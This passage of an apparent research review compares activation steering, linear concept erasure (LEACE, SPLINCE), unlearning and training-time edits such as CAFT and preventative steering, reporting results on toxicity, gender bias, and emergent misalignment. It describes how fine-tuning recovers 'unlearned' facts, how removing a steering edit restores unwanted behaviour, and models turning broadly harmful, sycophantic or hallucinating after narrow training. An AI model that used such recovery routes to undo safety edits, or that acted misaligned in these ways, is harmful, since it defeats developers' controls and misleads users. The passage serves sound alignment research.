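Adding the difference of means at one layer had almost no effect, while adding it at every layer sharply reduced toxicity but made the models write nonsense, which is rarely toxic. One would expect this if the shifts accumulate from layer to layer.

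Gemma was the only model on which fitting the layers jointly was clearly better than fitting them in order. On the other three models, the difference in toxicity was about one point, which is within the variation between runs. Lin-AcT's recomputed activations may therefore already prevent most of the accumulated error.

Joint fitting made a larger difference when Rodríguez and colleagues combined two edits, each fitted separately to make Gemma mention one subject, such as an elephant or football. About 1% of the texts mentioned both subjects with Lin-AcT, compared with 16% with LinEAS and 19% with LinEAS plus a penalty that limited the number of edited activations. They also steered an image generator towards styles such as watercolour and cyberpunk. An automatic score for style barely differed (0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for Lin-AcT), but ten participants preferred the LinEAS image in 63%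 of comparisons among three methods.

The table's last row shows each model after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same small set of sentences. All four fine-tuned models were less toxic than the same models with LinEAS and about as accurate on MMLU, but training took 99 minutes instead of nine. The comparison favours fine-tuning, because its reward came from the same toxicity classifier that scored the final responses.

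## Fine-tuning after removal, and removal during fine-tuning

Activation steering doesn't change a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the edit or train it further. Even with the edit in place, further training can make the class means unequal again. The outcome depends on which weights change and when the edit applies. A developer may keep the edit fixed and retrain only a linear output layer, someone else may train the whole network after a removal, or a developer may apply the edit only during training and lift it before deployment.

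### Retraining only the output layer

LEACE and an orthogonal projection along the line between the class means delete the same direction but put the edited vectors in different places. Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), which protects a task chosen in advance. Let Σ_XZ contain the covariances of the representation with the concept, and Σ_XY its covariances with the task label. For data with mean zero, SPLINCE is the matrix P that changes the vectors least while satisfying

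PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

The first condition makes the class means equal, as in LEACE. The second keeps the representation's covariance with the task unchanged, which is possible only if the task does not depend on the direction the edit has to delete.

Holsteg and colleagues prove that the choice among such erasers makes no difference once a developer retrains a linear output layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The proof assumes that the training loss has a single best solution.

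1. Take two projections, A and B, that delete the same directions. If A sends two inputs to the same point, the inputs differ only along deleted directions, so B also sends them to a single point.
2. An invertible linear map F therefore turns every vector edited by A into the same vector edited by B.
3. For any output weights θ on the first set of vectors, the weights (F⁻¹)ᵀθ give the same scores on the second set.
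4. Training can thus reach the same scores in both cases. Since the best solution is unique, both layers make identical predictions.

In the earlier two-dimensional LEACE example, the class means differ along (2, 1), and every eraser that deletes this direction keeps only t = 0.5x₁ − x₂. LEACE returns t·(1, −0.5), and the orthogonal projection returns 0.4t·(1, −2). If the task covaries only with the first coordinate, SPLINCE returns (2t, 0). A retrained layer can rescale t as needed, but a frozen layer that adds the two coordinates outputs 0.5t after LEACE, −0.4t after the orthogonal projection and 2t after SPLINCE, so the orthogonal projection reverses the layer's answers.

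The choice between edits also matters when the layer is regularised. To output t, a layer needs weights whose squares sum to at least 0.8 after LEACE, 1.25 after the orthogonal projection and 0.25 after SPLINCE, so a penalty on squared weights affects the three differently. Holsteg and colleagues tested this on a training set of biographies in which 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of the covariance with profession, and the orthogonal projection kept 0.1%. SPLINCE gave the most accurate regularised classifier, but its advantage disappeared as the penalty weakened, as the theorem implies. On all 28 professions, where gender and occupation are less closely associated, retrained classifiers reached 81.5% to 81.6% accuracy after all three edits. The gap in true-positive rates between women and men fell only from 14.2 points to about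 13.

Language models are usually too expensive to retrain, so Holsteg and colleagues also edited the last layer of frozen Llama models. They used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured how a profession affects the odds that the model continues with "he" instead of "she". Each entry in the table gives two factors. The first is the factor by which these odds multiply when a profession's stereotype score rises by one unit, and the second is the same measure for its factual gender score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". A factor of 1 means that the score has no influence on the odds.

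| Model | No edit | Orthogonal projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three edits removed most of the influence of stereotypes, but they differed widely in how much factual information the frozen layer could still use. After the SPLINCE edit, two of the models relied on factual gender more than before, so behaviour can change even when a covariance is kept fixed. On a second test, in which Llama 2 7B had to work out which profession a pronoun referred to, accuracy fell as SPLINCE edited more layers.

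The map F also matters for nonlinear readers, because a neural network can absorb it into its first layer and so recover exactly as much after SPLINCE as after LEACE. Choosing a different projection can make a frozen model behave better, but it adds no protection against someone who trains a new reader.

### Testing whether suppressed knowledge returns

Unlearning methods change a language model's weights so that it stops answering questions on a chosen subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would be the same had the fact been different. For example, the unlearned weights should be the same if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. An edit that acts only on activations always fails this standard because it leaves the weights unchanged.

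Their test looks for hidden facts by fine-tuning on other facts.

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth, and divide its accuracy by the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. The result is the recovery rate.

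The facts used for fine-tuning contain no clues to the test answers, so accuracy above chance has to come from information still in the weights.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference raises the loss on the facts to forget and lowers it on other text. RMU disturbs some layers' activations on the unwanted subject while preserving them on other text. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, every recovery rate was above 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on other questions to 25%, fine-tuning brought back most of the historical dates.

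Results were more encouraging when Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned the model on randomly generated birthdays and then applied the same methods to remove them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but below 35% for the other two methods. Guessing among four answers gives at least 25%, so little of the information had survived those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

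Another birthday experiment resembles an activation edit more closely. Deeb and Roger trained only the first half of the layers on the birthdays, then froze them and trained the second half to suppress the answers. The knowledge therefore had to remain in the early layers. Suppression cut accuracy from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

More recent tests showed similar weaknesses. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned models on paragraphs about 18 erased concepts, leaving out direct answers to the test questions. Accuracy recovered after both RMU and CRISP, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and the recovery had levelled off by the second pass. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which is meant to make unlearning harder to reverse, changed accuracy after fine-tuning by only about one point. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026),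 fine-tuning on harmless data tended to restore the forgotten content even when the data did not contain it, which the paper attributes to syntax. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) applies Deeb and Roger's test, including the historical dates, to RMU and two other unlearning losses, NPO and MLP Breaking.

None of these methods equalises means or covariances. RMU comes closest because it acts on activations, but it disturbs the activations for one subject and holds those for other subjects in place, which would, if anything, move the means further apart. These tests therefore do not directly measure what fine-tuning recovers after LEACE, QLEACE or MiMiC.

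The indirect evidence still suggests that recovery is likely if the earlier layers can change. Suppose a concept shifts only the first coordinate of a layer's output, with class means of +1 and −1, and a fixed eraser deletes that coordinate. If further training makes an earlier layer add a tenth of the first coordinate to the second, the class means of the second coordinate differ by 0.2. This difference passes through the eraser, and later layers can amplify it. Refitting the eraser would make the means equal again, but only until the next round of training.

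If the earlier layers stay frozen, the edited vectors cannot change and the class means remain equal. The later layers can still learn to use nonlinear differences, as the neural networks did on the face embeddings of He and colleagues. How quickly fine-tuning for an unrelated task would produce either kind of recovery is unknown. The unlearning results don't answer this question, because recalling a date is a different ability from reading a person's gender from a vector.

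### Deleting a direction during training

A developer who expects fine-tuning to teach a model an unwanted behaviour can apply an edit during training to keep the model from learning it. Much of the work on this concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on bad examples from a narrow domain, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe its steps.

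1. Fine-tune the model once, and record how its activations change.
2. Find the main directions of change with PCA, or break the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained for this purpose.
3. Have a person or another model read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, replacing each activation h at the chosen layers with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the selected directions.
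5. Remove the projection before using the model.

The projection also changes what the optimiser can learn. If the next layer multiplies the projected activation by a weight matrix W, the gradient for W has no component along the deleted directions, and neither does the gradient passed back to earlier layers. Training therefore doesn't push the model to use these directions, although other weight changes may still alter the activation along them as a side effect.

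*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on the two models that Casademunt and colleagues tested, which had 24 and 32 billion parameters. Someone has to find and interpret the directions anew for each model, which is a substantial practical burden.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, obtained the directions without training a misaligned model. He gave Qwen2.5-14B identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and used the main directions in which the activations differed. Projecting these out throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf does not specify in the main text whether the projection was still active during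 the test, so the result may not show how the fine-tuned model behaves without it.

The projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, such as reckless financial advice, and the model's score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf notes that this score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so the two are not independent. Even so, the projection may have worked by preventing the model from adopting a bad character at all. That would be acceptable if the training data contained only bad advice, but not if it also contained something useful.

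A method that blocks all learning looks excellent if the only test is how little bad behaviour the model learns, so Riché and colleagues used nine training sets that each also demonstrated a trait worth keeping. One set contained reckless advice about extreme sports written in French, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming reckless. Once the edits were lifted, CAFT on average gave a worse balance between wanted and unwanted traits than preventative steering did. The confidence intervals were wide, however, and this was not an exact replication of CAFT, because they took its directions from a model trained on separate data.

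### Adding the unwanted vector during training

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, pushes activations towards the unwanted trait by adding a multiple of a persona vector to them throughout fine-tuning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a persona vector as the difference between the mean activations from responses that show a trait, such as sycophancy, and those from responses that don't. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends.

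A model with one adjustable number shows why this can work. Suppose the weights produce the trait at level b, which starts at 0, and the training data fit best when the total level is 3. If the developer adds a steering shift of a during training, the loss is (b + a − 3)², and training moves b to 3 − a. The table gives the trait level that remains after the developer removes the shift.

| Edit during training | Trait level afterwards |
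|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Add 3 | 0 |
| Add 5 | −2 |
| Subtract 3 | 6 |
| Delete the component | 0 |

Deleting the component works because the loss no longer depends on b, so training doesn't change it. Subtracting the trait backfires because training adjusts the weights to compensate. In an example Nadaf reports, Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, though each condition had only one training run. Real models can also fit the data along other directions, so one vector may account for only part of a trait.

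In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) tested the method on a harmless task, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff. Learning the facts also made the model more willing to invent answers to other questions. Steering at run time and preventative steering could each return this tendency to its original level, but they had different drawbacks.

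| Model | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6% |
| After fine-tuning | 93% |
| After fine-tuning, steered at run time | 37% |
| After fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Run-time steering also substantially lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, while preventative steering preserved it. When Chen and Arditi applied preventative steering to ordinary medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell below their original levels to almost zero. The one-number model behaves the same way when fitting the data requires no change in the trait, because training then moves b below zero.

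Tang, Murillo and colleagues found much weaker suppression in a November 2026 audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering they tried, sycophancy was still 28–76% and hallucination 70–95% after they removed the steering. Their training data demonstrated the trait directly, and they steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Either difference could explain the weaker effect.

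Tang and colleagues also found side effects that did not appear in general ability scores. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength. But steering against hallucination cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B complied with harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4% on one safety test. Some of that drop may only have restored refusals that the fine-tuning data had weakened. Steering against sycophancy raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance rate on the same test from 8.2% to 11.9%, though its results on another safety test improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run.

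Riché and colleagues found that preventative steering was among the best of the older methods they compared. It also worked in two of three cases where an instruction could not reliably make the model show the unwanted trait. They picked the best of three steering vectors for each misalignment task, so a developer who has to choose one in advance might do somewhat worse.

### Does it matter where or when the edit acts?

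A run-time edit leaves the learned weights in place, so the behaviour returns when someone removes the edit. Even while the edit is active, the model may produce the behaviour through directions the edit doesn't touch. An edit during training can instead stop the model from learning the behaviour. If this explanation is right, the same edit should work better during training than afterwards.

Two direct comparisons support this. When Nadaf applied his projection to an already misaligned model as it generated text, it removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a confidence interval from 17% to 52%. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) studied a model that had learned to reproduce what its training data warned against. Setting the relevant features to zero at run time left the rate of this behaviour at 88%, while fine-tuning with the same features set to zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest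 loss of programming ability. Chen and Arditi's result supports this less clearly, because run-time steering suppressed hallucination just as completely but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of the new facts.

The explanation fails if it means that editing weights is always better than editing activations. Nadaf tried three ways of removing the misalignment from the weights after training, and none worked. In one, he subtracted the part of the weight change along his directions, but this was only 0.3% of the total. After another, the same small push along those directions triggered misalignment as easily as before. Filtering the directions out of the weight updates during training also failed, with 26.6% of answers misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the filter. On this evidence, which comes from a single model, the edit worked best when applied to activations during training.

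A training-time edit also has to be strong enough that training doesn't bypass it. Nadaf describes two published penalties that discouraged unwanted directions without deleting them. With one, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. With the other, misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. The training method can matter as well. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The model became broadly misaligned when they trained a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights, which moved its activations away from the misalignment direction. A projection chosen for the first kind of training might therefore have little to prevent in the second.

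Preventing a behaviour is also easier than removing one. Most of the facts that returned in Deeb and Roger's tests came from pretraining, so the models had learned them before anyone tried to suppress them. CAFT and preventative steering start from a model that doesn't yet show the unwanted behaviour and try to keep it that way, but they don't remove the ability to behave badly. When Nadaf added his directions to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned.

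It is still unknown whether the protection survives another round of training. Chen and Arditi, Tang and colleagues, and Nadaf did not fine-tune their protected models again on the bad data with the edit switched off. In the one-number model, that second round would move b back to 3.
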